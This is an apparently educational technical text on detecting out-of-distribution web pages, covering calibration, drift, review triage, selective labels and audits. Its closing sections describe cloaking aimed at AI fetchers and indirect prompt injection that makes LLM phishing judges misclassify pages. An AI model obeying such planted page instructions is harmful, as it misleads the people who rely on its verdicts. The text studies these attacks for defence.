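### When calibration pages differ from the crawl

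Thresholds often fail because the calibration texts come from a different population than the pages being checked. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured such a failure on real web pages, using two detectors of AI-written text. Open Pangram is a trained classifier, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two language models. For English, the researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, then applied it to Common Crawl pages from before 2022, when AI-written pages were very rare.

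| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Pages in English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English-only pages on .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only pages on .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only pages of 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only pages of 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Nearly all these flags must be false positives. A newer commercial model from Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages sampled from the same period, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram flagged.

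These detectors look for AI-written text rather than OOD pages, but an OOD threshold set on clean benchmark text could fail in the same way. Open Pangram wrongly flagged bilingual pages like the spoon catalogue at more than 28 times the intended rate, and Binoculars did so at nearly three times the intended rate. Calibrating on pages from the crawl itself would correct the overall false-flag rate, but the rate would still differ between kinds of page unless the operator also set separate thresholds for groups of sites.

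### How many calibration pages to use

Even with exchangeable pages, the 5% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator usually has just one, and the actual false-flag rate with that set may be above 5%. Bates and colleagues show that, for a cutoff α, this rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

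The next table applies this to a 1% cutoff and the 980,000 in-distribution pages of the example crawl. Each range covers 95% of calibration sets.

| Calibration pages | Actual false-flag rate | False flags in the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.03% to 3.7% | 250 to 35,800 |
| 999 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 4,700 to 16,600 |
| 9,999 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 8,000 to 11,800 |

Stricter cutoffs need larger calibration sets because they depend on the few most unusual calibration pages.

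An operator who can't collect more pages can use corrected p-values instead. Bates and colleagues describe several corrections that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration pages, one of them raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the lowest possible p-value, 0.001, to about 0.0046. The higher values protect against an unlucky calibration set, but the system catches fewer OOD pages.

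### Limiting the share of false flags

A reviewer who works through the flags cares about how many of them are false, which a fixed p-value cutoff doesn't control. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags. The operator chooses a limit α and sorts the m pages by p-value, lowest first. The procedure then finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value satisfies:

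p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ rα / m

The procedure flags the first r pages. If every page were ordinary, a cutoff t would produce about tm false flags. Dividing tm by the actual number of flags gives a slightly cautious estimate of the share of flags that are false. The procedure picks the loosest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below α.

In the example crawl, a cutoff of 0.01 gives an estimated false-alarm share of 10,000 / 15,800, or 63% of flagged pages. An operator who wants at most 10% needs a much stricter cutoff. If 3,000 pages had p-values of 0.0003 or less, the estimate at that cutoff would be 300 / 3,000, or 10%, and the procedure could flag them. About 2,700 of them would be OOD, so the system would miss more than 17,000 other OOD pages. If no cutoff met the 10% limit, the procedure would flag nothing.

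The calibration set also has to be large enough, because the lowest possible p-value with n calibration pages is 1/(n + 1). Reaching 0.0003 requires at least 3,333 pages.

All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to rise and fall together. If that set happens to contain many strange pages, every new page looks more ordinary. Such dependence can invalidate some statistical procedures, but Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg limit still holds on average over calibration sets.

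When many pages are OOD, the procedure is stricter than necessary. If 40% of a crawl were OOD, a limit of 10% would hold the average false share to 6%. Storey's correction estimates the proportion of ordinary pages from the higher p-values and loosens the cutoff accordingly. The same team proved that the correction also works with conformal p-values.

### Many pages from one site

The Benjamini-Hochberg result assumes that the ordinary pages are independent, but pages from the same site are not. If the detector scores their shared template as unusual, hundreds of pages may get low p-values. Visokay and colleagues found that their false positives clustered within sites, which suggests that templates were triggering the detector.

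Combining p-values from one site can make weak evidence look strong. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, adds up −2 log p over the pages. Suppose ten pages from the workshop's site each have a p-value of 0.2. The sum is 32.2, just above 31.4, the level that ten independent ordinary pages would exceed only 5% of the time. But if all ten values come from one unusual template, they count as a single piece of evidence with a p-value of 0.2.

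Fisher's method can fail even when the pages are independent, because their p-values share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculated that, in large samples with three times as many new pages as calibration pages, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time on average. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. They provide a corrected version of the method, but it doesn't account for shared templates.

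Calibration sets have the same weakness. Suppose an operator collects 100 pages from each of 100 sites, and two pages from one site have a correlation of 0.1 in whether they exceed the threshold. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the 10,000 pages provide as much information as 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 920, independent ones. A better calibration set has a few pages from each of many sites, weighted to match the crawl. Visokay and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 sites, with a median of six pages each, and weighted their estimates in a similar way.

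### How the web drifts

A threshold that was right last year can flag more pages this year because the web has changed. One of the best-measured changes is the growth of AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimate from 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots that the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

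Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) also used Open Pangram, on 490,000 English pages. It estimated that the share of .com pages written with AI rose from 1.1% in the first half of 2021 to 9.4% in the first half of 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share for .com pages in all languages at 29.5% in August 2026.

The gap is partly because Pew reports raw flags, whereas the other team corrects for missed AI text. Pew probably also used a stricter cutoff, since it flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, while the other team's setting flagged 5.2% of English .com pages from before 2022. The level of AI text is therefore uncertain, but both studies show a steep rise.

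Neither study measured the effect on OOD detectors, but it could be large. Suppose a detector whose reference set predates 2022 flags 5% of human-written pages and 30% of AI-written ones. When AI-written pages make up 24% of the crawl, the detector flags 11% of all pages, more than double the rate for human-written pages alone. If the AI-written share keeps growing by 8.1 points a year, the flag rate will rise by about two points a year.

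The effect of AI-written text depends on the detector. A detector that flags only high perplexity might flag fewer pages, because AI-written text tends to be predictable. The effect would also vary between sites. In August 2026, the estimated share of AI text was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which include many small businesses, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones.

Human writing changes too. Ren and colleagues found that a method for estimating the share of AI-written sentences, trained on scientific abstracts from 2010, gave an estimate of 15.1% for abstracts from 2020, when the true share was close to zero.

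### Recalibrating without hiding the change

If the flag rate rises because the crawl has moved away from the evaluation model's training distribution, the extra flags are correct. Drawing a new calibration set from the latest crawl and resetting the threshold to flag 5% of it would restore the old flag rate, but it would also remove a useful warning. The detector would then treat new kinds of page as familiar, even though the evaluation model never trained on them.

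If the detector starts flagging a larger share of pages, an operator can first run the original calibration pages through the current software. If the detector now flags more of those pages too, the cause is probably a software change, such as a new extractor that leaves menus in the text. If it still flags 5% of them but 11% of new pages, the web has probably changed.

People can then score a sample of the newly flagged pages. If the evaluation model scores them accurately, the operator can reasonably add such pages to the reference and calibration sets, keeping the two separate. If it scores them badly, the model needs retraining, and the operator then has to rebuild the reference set and choose a new threshold.

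For some tasks, good calibration pages are becoming hard to find. Ren and colleagues point out that human writing from before 2022 is increasingly outdated, and that newer text may not have been written by people. An operator whose evaluation model was trained on human writing faces the same problem when refreshing the calibration set.

### Updating the threshold from human labels

A conformal threshold limits how many ordinary pages the system flags. Some operators care more about how many OOD pages it accepts, for example when a moderation model might wrongly pass harmful material. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) designed a method for this case in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*. They use "false positive" to mean an OOD input that the detector accepts, the reverse of a false flag. They note that the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of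 familiar inputs, also accepted 60% to 96% of unfamiliar images in a standard benchmark.

Their system starts by sending every input to a human expert. Once it has found enough OOD inputs, it begins to accept the most familiar-looking inputs automatically. Experts still label everything it flags, plus a random sample of what it accepts. In the experiments, that sample was one accepted input in five.

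The method uses the random checks to estimate how many OOD inputs the system misses. Suppose experts have confirmed 180 flagged pages as OOD and found another 4 among the one-in-five checks. Each of the 4 stands for five pages, so the system has missed about 20 out of 200, or 10%. The method adds a margin for chance to this estimate. It then picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the total within the operator's limit.

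The method learns slowly when OOD inputs are rare. The table shows how many inputs experts had to label in a simulation before the system could accept any automatically with a limit of 5%.

| Share of inputs that were OOD | Inputs labelled first |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

In every row, that comes to about 354 OOD inputs. At the example crawl's 2% rate, people would first have to label about 17,700 pages to find that many. After that, checking a fifth of the accepted pages would take well over 100,000 labels per million pages. An operator could check one in a thousand instead, but each missed page found would count as 1,000 in the estimate, so finding just one could change it sharply.

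A strict limit on accepted OOD inputs also requires a good detector. In the simulation, where the AUROC was about 0.98, accepting only 5% of OOD inputs meant flagging about 11% of ordinary ones. If the two groups' scores have the same bell-shaped spread but the AUROC is only 0.76, the same limit means flagging about 74% of ordinary inputs, which would send most of a crawl to reviewers.

This threshold goes out of date when the kind of OOD input changes, whereas a conformal threshold depends only on the ordinary pages. To adapt faster, Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from only the most recent OOD labels. In their tests, using fewer recent labels detected a change sooner but made the estimate less certain, so the system had to flag more ordinary inputs. A cautious version of the system discards the old labels when it detects a change and goes back to sending everything to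 experts. Before it detects the change, it may accept more OOD inputs than the limit allows.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses the labels to retrain the detector score as well as to move the threshold. On image benchmarks, this let the system accept more of the familiar inputs under the same limit. The guarantee assumes that the kinds of OOD input stay the same, and the system can temporarily exceed the limit after they change. The proof also requires that each new score's threshold be set using only labels collected after that score was trained, so every retraining requires fresh labels.

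## What happens to a flagged page

A threshold only marks pages as unusual, and the operator has to decide what to do with them. In the example crawl, the looser threshold flagged 61,000 of a million pages, about 49,000 of which were ordinary. Reading all the flagged pages at two minutes each would take more than 2,000 hours, and deleting them all would discard the valid ones too.

The system can also fetch the page again, which is the right response if the text never arrived or came from a firewall. Its other options are to pass the page to a stronger model, send it to a person, keep it with a lower weight, or exclude it. A second fetch or a stronger model usually costs much less than a person's time, but a stronger model may make the same mistakes as the first. For example, several language models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site with another organisation's.

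### Choosing by cost

A model has a reject option if it can decline to make a prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on the idea back to 1970. The usual way to decide when to decline is to compare the expected loss from predicting with the expected loss from declining.

Let p be the probability that a page is valid, meaning that a careful reader would keep it. Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to excluding a valid page, 4 to including an invalid one, and 1 to a review, and that a review always gives the right answer.

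| Action | Expected cost | p = 0.05 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 10p | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Include | 4(1 − p) | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Excluding a page has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 10p < 1, so the system excludes pages with p below 0.10. Including a page has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when 4(1 − p) < 1, so the system includes pages with p above 0.75. A person reviews the rest.

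Without reviewers, the system would use a single cutoff at p = 0.29, where 10p = 4(1 − p). Both actions cost 2.86 there, so a review that cost more would never be worthwhile. Reviewer mistakes also narrow the range of p in which review is worthwhile. If reviewers were wrong about one page in ten, a review would cost 1.4 + 0.6p on average, and the system would send them only pages with p between 0.15 and 0.57.

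A stronger model can be worth using even if it settles few cases. Suppose it costs 0.05 per page and sometimes raises p reliably to 0.90. Including such a page costs 0.4, while reviewing it costs 1. Each page the model settles therefore saves 0.6, so it breaks even if it settles one page in twelve.

Keeping a page with weight w has an expected loss of 4w(1 − p) + 10(1 − w)p. This is linear in w, so either full inclusion or full exclusion is always at least as good as a partial weight. A partial weight makes sense if harm grows faster than the number of bad pages, for example if a little spam barely affects a training corpus but a lot damages it.

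All these calculations need a trustworthy p, and the operator doesn't have one for an OOD page. If the quality filter gives the spoon catalogue 0.99 and the system uses that number as p, it will include the page at an apparent expected loss of 0.04. If the filter had extrapolated to 0.01 instead, the system would have excluded the same page. A person wouldn't see the page in either case.

An operator can still estimate p for flagged pages as a group. If people read 200 randomly chosen flagged pages and find 130 valid, p is about 0.65, with a margin of error of roughly 0.07. That whole range falls between 0.10 and 0.75, so the system should send such pages to review. A group average can hide large differences, though. If 95% of flagged shop pages were valid but only 5% of flagged machine code pages were, the system could include the shop pages and exclude the machine code pages without reviewing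 either.

### Hard pages and foreign pages

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't find the right answer for an input, and in novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data. More training data can help with novelty, but it won't necessarily help with ambiguity, because similar pages may deserve different labels or the model may be too simple.

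A detector that runs before the evaluation model saves the compute needed to score the pages it rejects. But it can't use the model's output to find familiar pages that the model is likely to get wrong. The model's confidence can help find those pages, but it may be high on unfamiliar pages.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Selective classification means letting a classifier answer only some inputs. Their goal is to minimise errors on familiar inputs plus the number of foreign inputs accepted, with a limit on how many inputs the system may reject. The best rule is to abstain when:

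(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − max_y P_in(y | x)) + c_out · P_out(x) / P_in(x) > c_in

The first term depends on the chance that the most likely label is wrong, assuming the input is familiar. The second depends on how much more common such an input is among foreign inputs than among familiar ones. The constant c_in is the penalty for abstaining on a familiar input, and c_out is the penalty for accepting a foreign one. The table uses invented pages, with c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.1.

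| Page | Top probability | P_out / P_in | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news report | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.045 | Score |
| News report that reads like an opinion column | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.290 | Abstain |
| Spoon catalogue | 0.99 | 5 | 0.507 | Abstain |
| Parish newsletter | 0.80 | 1 | 0.240 | Abstain |

The newsletter is only somewhat ambiguous and somewhat foreign. Its two terms, 0.14 and 0.10, are each below 0.2 but add up to 0.24. In effect, the rule requires higher confidence for more unusual pages. With these costs, a page needs a top probability of at least 0.71 if the ratio is 0 and 0.86 if it is 1. If the ratio is above 2, no level of confidence is enough.

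The tests used only images. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a classifier trained on ImageNet and averaged the penalty for accepted inputs over different abstention rates. Accepting a foreign image carried three times the penalty of an error on a familiar one. One version of their rule had the lowest average penalty on five of eight foreign collections. On a collection of celebrity photographs, its penalty was 0.145, compared with 0.241 for the top probability alone and 0.178 for the best earlier method of combining scores.

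But on ImageNet-O, the same version had a cost of 0.378, worse than the 0.325 for the top probability alone. Narasimhan and colleagues say the OOD scores they used were not very effective on the remaining collections. Adding a poor detector can therefore make decisions worse, even with the right formula.

Another version of the rule estimates the density ratio from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and foreign images. An operator could use a crawl in much the same way. This version often did best when the mixture contained the same kind of foreign images as the test, but the versions trained without foreign images often did better when the mixture contained a different kind.

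The rule also counts every accepted foreign input as a mistake. This makes sense for a photograph that belongs to none of the classifier's categories, but not for a page that is unfamiliar only in style, because the model may still score that page correctly.

### Spending a limited review budget

Reviewers can rarely read every page that the cost rule would send them. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) studied how to choose two thresholds when the number of reviews is limited. Their system rejects items that score below the lower threshold, accepts those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to people.

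If all errors are equally serious, reviewing an item with probability p prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.05 at p = 0.95. When reviewers start with the most doubtful items, each additional review therefore prevents fewer errors.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 items at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. When a fifth of the items went to review, the best F1 was about 0.93. More review raised F1 further, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Precision (the share of accepted items that are correct) rose sharply with a little review and then levelled off, while recall (the share of correct items that are accepted) rose more gradually.

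Unequal costs change which pages should be reviewed first. With the costs of 10, 4 and 1, a review saves 1.86 at p = 0.29, 1.00 at p = 0.50 and 0.20 at p = 0.70. If the queue were centred on 0.50, reviewers would spend too much time on pages the system could include fairly safely.

They also applied the method to their company's system for matching records that refer to the same person or thing. They calculated an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of the record pairs going to review. But they had no correct labels for these pairs, so they assumed the system's own probabilities were accurate. The calculated F1 would be just as high if the system were overconfident. The analysis also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

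A queue ordered by uncertainty misses confident errors, which are a particular risk on unfamiliar inputs. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) tested alternatives with classifiers that labelled network traffic as harmless or an attack. Each test included a type of attack missing from the training data, and reviewers could check 10% of the items. The table shows the average number of errors they would correct with each of three ways of choosing what to check.

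| Data and new attack type | Reviews | Uncertainty | Energy | PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 188 | 328 |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 827 | 1,887 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 428 | 781 |
| TON, XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 410 | 463 |

Ordering the queue by energy, the OOD score based on logits, led to fewer corrected errors than ordering it by uncertainty in three of the four tests. PairAudit starts with the uncertainty queue and proposes replacing up to a third of it with items whose predicted labels look odd compared with those of their neighbours in the network. Reviewers first check random pairs, each made up of a proposed replacement and an item that would be removed. If the replacements contain clearly more errors, PairAudit adopts them. These checks used 5% to 7% of the budget.

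In a separate test on a network of physicists, the proposed replacements were worse than the original queue. Using them without a check would have lost 257 corrections, but PairAudit rejected them early, which limited the loss to 23.

Tao and Jiang chose the four security tasks retrospectively, and PairAudit started with traffic labelled harmless. It still did better than the uncertainty queue in the two tests where they gave that queue the same priority. Web pages differ from network traffic, but an operator could treat pages that link to each other or share a host as neighbours, and could check any proposed queue on a small paired sample before adopting it.

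### A production system at Pinterest

The image-sharing service Pinterest runs a triage system that Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PINSIEVE*, describe in detail. Small models and rules settle the easy items first. PinSieve then handles the "grey zone" that they leave unresolved, using a compact vision-language model, which reads an image together with its text. The model gives each item x a score s(x) for one kind of low quality, and the system applies a single threshold τ:

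- if s(x) < τ, the item passes without review;
- if s(x) ≥ τ, the item goes to a person.

The model never excludes an item by itself. Pinterest sets τ to keep the miss rate, the share of low-quality items that pass without review, within a target. Before launch, PinSieve ran alongside the previous system for three weeks without affecting any decisions.

PinSieve passed 41.99% of grey-zone items, compared with 20.48% for the previous system, and its estimated miss rate was slightly lower, at 13.18%. Review productivity rose by 25.7%, from 1.205 to 1.515 on the company's scale, and operating cost fell by 16.2%. Results arrived the same day instead of the next. These gains came from using a stronger model only on items that cheaper ones couldn't settle.

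PinSieve provides only indirect evidence about how to handle out-of-distribution web pages. It processes images with text rather than whole pages, and it routes them by a quality score, without an out-of-distribution detector. An item unlike anything in its training data will pass without review if its score is low. An operator could add a detector that sends such items to a person, but PinSieve's results don't show how many extra reviews that would require.

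### Why retraining can deepen blind spots

PinSieve's main lesson for other operators is that triage determines which items later get labeled. Pinterest's reviewers label the items the model sends them by default, but only a small sample of the items it passes. If the model wrongly passes a certain kind of item, its developers get few labeled examples for correcting it.

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. An older name is the apple-tasting problem, which *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains with a packing plant where a worker can tell whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. If people review only the pages a web filter flags, the operator learns little about the pages that passed. The reverse happens if feedback comes only from users of the kept pages, because the operator then learns nothing about the excluded ones.

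Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can lead as far from the right model as the allowed settings permit, even if the population never changes. Their example translates easily to web pages. Suppose every page is valid, 90% are catalogues (x = −1) and 10% are articles (x = 1). A simple model estimates the probability that a page is valid as:

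p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The setting θ can be anything from 0 to 4. Raising it increases p for articles and reduces it for catalogues. With labels for all pages, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives both kinds a p of 0.5. Suppose the operator starts with θ = 1 and accepts only pages with p of at least 0.5. The system then accepts only articles, all of which are valid. Retraining on them raises θ to 4, which gives articles a p of 0.98 and catalogues 0.02. The system now excludes 90% of the pages, all of them valid, and every label it collects seems to confirm the decision.

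The example is deliberately extreme, because this model can't accept both kinds of page at once. A more flexible model could, but it would still have no labels showing that the catalogues were valid. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst plausible labels for rejected cases, which limits how far the model can be from the right one. The limit is tighter when there are more labels or when the operator can rule out more possibilities.

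Gao and colleagues tested ways of retraining PinSieve on past data. In one test, they compared four ways of choosing examples. The table shows the share of low-quality items missed if the lowest-scoring half of all items passes.

| Examples used for retraining | Low-quality items missed |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 15.6% |
| Items the model was uncertain about | 16.0% |
| Mixture of sources | 21.4% |
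| The model's own errors | 71.9% |

A filter that passed a random half of the items would miss about 50%, so the model retrained on its errors ranked items worse than chance. The researchers suggest that it overfitted the distorted labels. This may be partly because a classifier's errors are mostly good items with high scores and bad items with low ones, so training on those alone can teach it to reverse its ranking.

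Retraining on carefully chosen samples reduced misses in a simulation of monthly updates over six months. At the same setting, the average miss rate was 21.7% with no retraining, 17.7% with retraining on random samples, and 13.3% with retraining on a mixture of representative, uncertain and recent items. The mixture's share of bad items and spread of scores had to stay close to those of normal traffic. These results come from past data, so they don't show how well the method would work in live use.

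### Auditing pages that nobody reviewed

An operator can't use reviewed pages alone to estimate what the system missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any system that selects some items for review and leaves out the rest. Two crawls could have identical pages and identical labels on the reviewed ones, while every unreviewed page is worthless in one crawl and valid in the other. The operator would have the same information in both cases, so no calculation could tell them apart.

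The remedy is to draw a random sample from the unreviewed pages. If an audit of n such pages finds no valid ones, the operator can be 95% confident that the share of valid pages among them is at most:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Suppose the system has excluded 50,000 pages, and people read a random 300 of them without finding a valid one. The upper limit on the share of valid pages is then about 1%, so as many as 500 valid pages could have been excluded. To lower that limit to 50 pages, people would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen pages without finding a valid one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that ruling out m missed pages among N takes a number of labels roughly proportional to N/m, even if the auditor chooses each page based on earlier results.

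The guarantee applies only to a filter fixed before the audit. If the operator uses the audit's findings to change the filter, they need fresh labels to certify the new version. The calculation also assumes that auditors make no mistakes. Meta's *prevalence metric* describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to harmful content, and it acknowledges that labellers sometimes mark harmful content as harmless and harmless content as harmful. For very rare violations, Meta too can give only an upper limit on the share of views.

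### Correcting for unequal audit rates

An operator may want to audit doubtful pages more often, since errors are more common among them, but this makes the labelled pages unrepresentative. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) notes that prioritised audits create this bias even before the incoming data change, and corrects for it using the known probability of requesting each label.

The correction is called inverse-propensity weighting. If a page had probability q of receiving a label, its label counts 1/q times. PinSieve's estimated miss rate uses the formula:

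miss rate = (sum of 1/q over labelled bad pages that passed) / (sum of 1/q over all labelled bad pages)

The one-in-five checks described earlier used the same idea with a single audit rate, so each missed page counted as five. The next example has three rates.

| Pages | Number | Audit rate q | Labels | Bad pages found | Weight 1/q | Estimated bad pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
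| Passed, near the threshold | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Passed, far from the threshold | 7,000 | 1% | 70 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The system passed an estimated 200 of 500 bad pages, a miss rate of 40%. An unweighted count of the labelled pages would give only 11 passed pages among 311 bad ones, a miss rate of 3.5%. The operator can apply the same weights to each example's loss when retraining, so that the labelled pages represent all the pages the system handled.

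The correction increases random error. The estimate would have been 25% if the 70 audits far from the threshold had found no bad pages, and 50% if they had found two. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights to reduce this instability. In the example, a cap of 50 would give 33%, and estimates made with that cap would vary less but be too low on average. Auditing more pages with large weights reduces the random error without introducing that bias.

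Operators can also use a model to help choose the audit rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that takes daily samples weighted toward widely viewed and high-risk content. Because each item's chance of selection is known, the prevalence estimates can remain unbiased.

Weighting can't correct for an audit rate of zero. If the system immediately deletes every page below p = 0.10, later audits can't show that some were valid spoon catalogues. The operator therefore has to store at least a random sample of excluded pages. The operator also has to record each page's q when the system makes the decision, because q may be impossible to reconstruct after the model or threshold has changed.

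## Pages built to fool the detector

Unlike the spoon catalogue, some pages are designed to confuse a quality filter. An adversary may want a harmful page to look ordinary so that it passes through the pipeline, or may want someone else's valid site flagged so that the pipeline discards it. A defence against one of these aims can make the other easier.

### Imitations of trusted sites

A phishing page imitates a trusted site to collect passwords or payments. Suppose a criminal copies the workshop's catalogue word for word and adds a false payment form. If the extractor returns the same text for both pages, they will have the same perplexity, embedding and evaluation-model confidence. A detector that uses only text must therefore give both pages the same score, and any threshold that flags the copy will also flag the genuine catalogue.

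Real imitations are less exact, but they copy words better than appearance. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models imitate the login pages of four well-known companies and compared the results with 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals use. The company's name appeared on 84.4% of the generated pages, but a logo recogniser found the logo on only 18.2%. For the kits, the figures were 90.6% and 42.2%. People who saw the generated pages beside the genuine ones rated their similarity at 2.02 out of 5 on average. A detector that examines a screenshot therefore has more differences to detect than one that reads the text.

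Some phishing detectors ignore a page's text. SpecularNet, described in *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (Song, Casas and Meo, 2026), uses only the domain name and HTML structure, because text copied from a legitimate site is uninformative or misleading. It had an F1 of 93.9% on benchmark pages. Its training pages dated from 2021, but it still performed well on 6,000 sites collected in 2026. However, SpecularNet is a classifier trained on known phishing pages, so its success doesn't show that phishing pages are unusual.

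Another common method identifies the company a page appears to belong to and checks whether that company owns the domain. Like the test for soft 404s, this method looks for a mismatch, so even a perfect copy fails. It works less well for the workshop, because the workshop is unlikely to be on any list of known brands.

Attackers also respond to detectors. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) notes that many studies report accuracy above 95% but test on fixed data, as if attackers never adapted. When the researchers simulated attackers who removed signs of phishing, a few easy changes were often enough to evade detection. More than 80% of the evasions they traced concentrated on the same three surface features.

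### Showing the crawler a different page

Cloaking means serving a crawler one page and visitors another. A harmful site could show the crawler a harmless article, and every text detector would accept it because its text is ordinary. To detect this, the operator has to fetch the page again as a visitor would.

Two copies of an honest page can differ too, because headlines and advertisements change. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, allowed for this by fetching each page with a browser both before and after requesting it under the name of an AI service. Let r₁ and r₂ be the browser's copies and p the AI service's copy. The distance δ between two copies is 0 if their text is the same and 1 if they share no short sequences of text. The excess difference is:

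Δ = min( δ(r₁, p), δ(r₂, p) ) − δ(r₁, r₂)

Suppose the browser's two copies differ by 0.10. If the AI service's copy differs from them by 0.12 and 0.15, the smaller difference exceeds 0.10 by only 0.02, which is probably ordinary variation. If it differs by 0.60 and 0.62, the excess is 0.50. The researchers used a third browser fetch to set their thresholds. When the copies differed only by chance, the calibrated test flagged 0.9% of sites, while an uncalibrated comparison flagged 7.2%.

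In an October 2026 test of 4,705 popular sites, 21.2% refused requests that named ChatGPT's page fetcher, and 4.6% sent altered content in response. An invented research bot received altered content from 2.9% of sites, so most of the alterations weren't specific to AI services. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text that browsers didn't receive. One of them, a major news publisher, gave AI services a page containing a bank's sponsored copy.

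Most of the differences were refusals, which are weak evidence of deceit. Of the refusals to fetchers that act for a user, 88% came from sites whose published crawler rules didn't forbid those fetchers. Anthropic's own fetcher, whose address sites can verify, received 77% of a sample of pages that sites had refused to serve to the researchers' imitation of it. An operator should therefore treat a refusal as a failed fetch and compare content only when both requests succeed.

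The comparison can also miss cloaking. Chen and colleagues couldn't send requests from the AI companies' own addresses, so their main test would miss a site that changes its content only for those addresses. The test also compares only text, so it would miss changes to images.

### Text addressed to a language model

Some pages contain instructions for any language model that reads them, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl for known forms of such instructions and confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages, about eight pages per million. This is a minimum, because a keyword search misses wording nobody anticipated.

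About 70% of the instructions in their full collection were in parts of the response that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers, which the server sends ahead of the page. An extractor that keeps only visible text removes these instructions before any model reads them. A judge that receives raw HTML still gets those in comments and metadata, but not those in the headers.

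A text detector may miss the instructions that remain. They are often fluent sentences, so their perplexity may not be high, and averaging the score over a long page hides a short passage. Scoring the page in chunks helps only if the passage differs enough from the reference set.

Searching for known phrases is more direct, but it also flags harmless pages. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their Common Crawl matches on review, often because the page was a tutorial, documentation or a news story about such attacks. The matches came from 999 hosts, and a pipeline that discarded every host with a match would have lost 714 that had no confirmed case.

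Confirmed instructions aren't always attacks. Many were attempts by site owners to protect their content or identify AI bots. Most of the instructions had little effect. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise such pages, smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials with plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

Instructions written for a particular judge can work much better. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) added inconspicuous messages to imitation login pages and asked four models whether the pages were phishing. All four models had identified the pages correctly without the messages. When the models were given a simple prompt, GPT-5 failed on 39.9% of the pages with messages and Llama 4 Maverick failed on 84.7%. These figures include refusals and unusable replies. The researchers then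 marked page content as untrusted, supplied a list of brands' real domains and checked the format of each reply. GPT-5's failure rate fell to 0.3%, but Llama's was still 61.7%.

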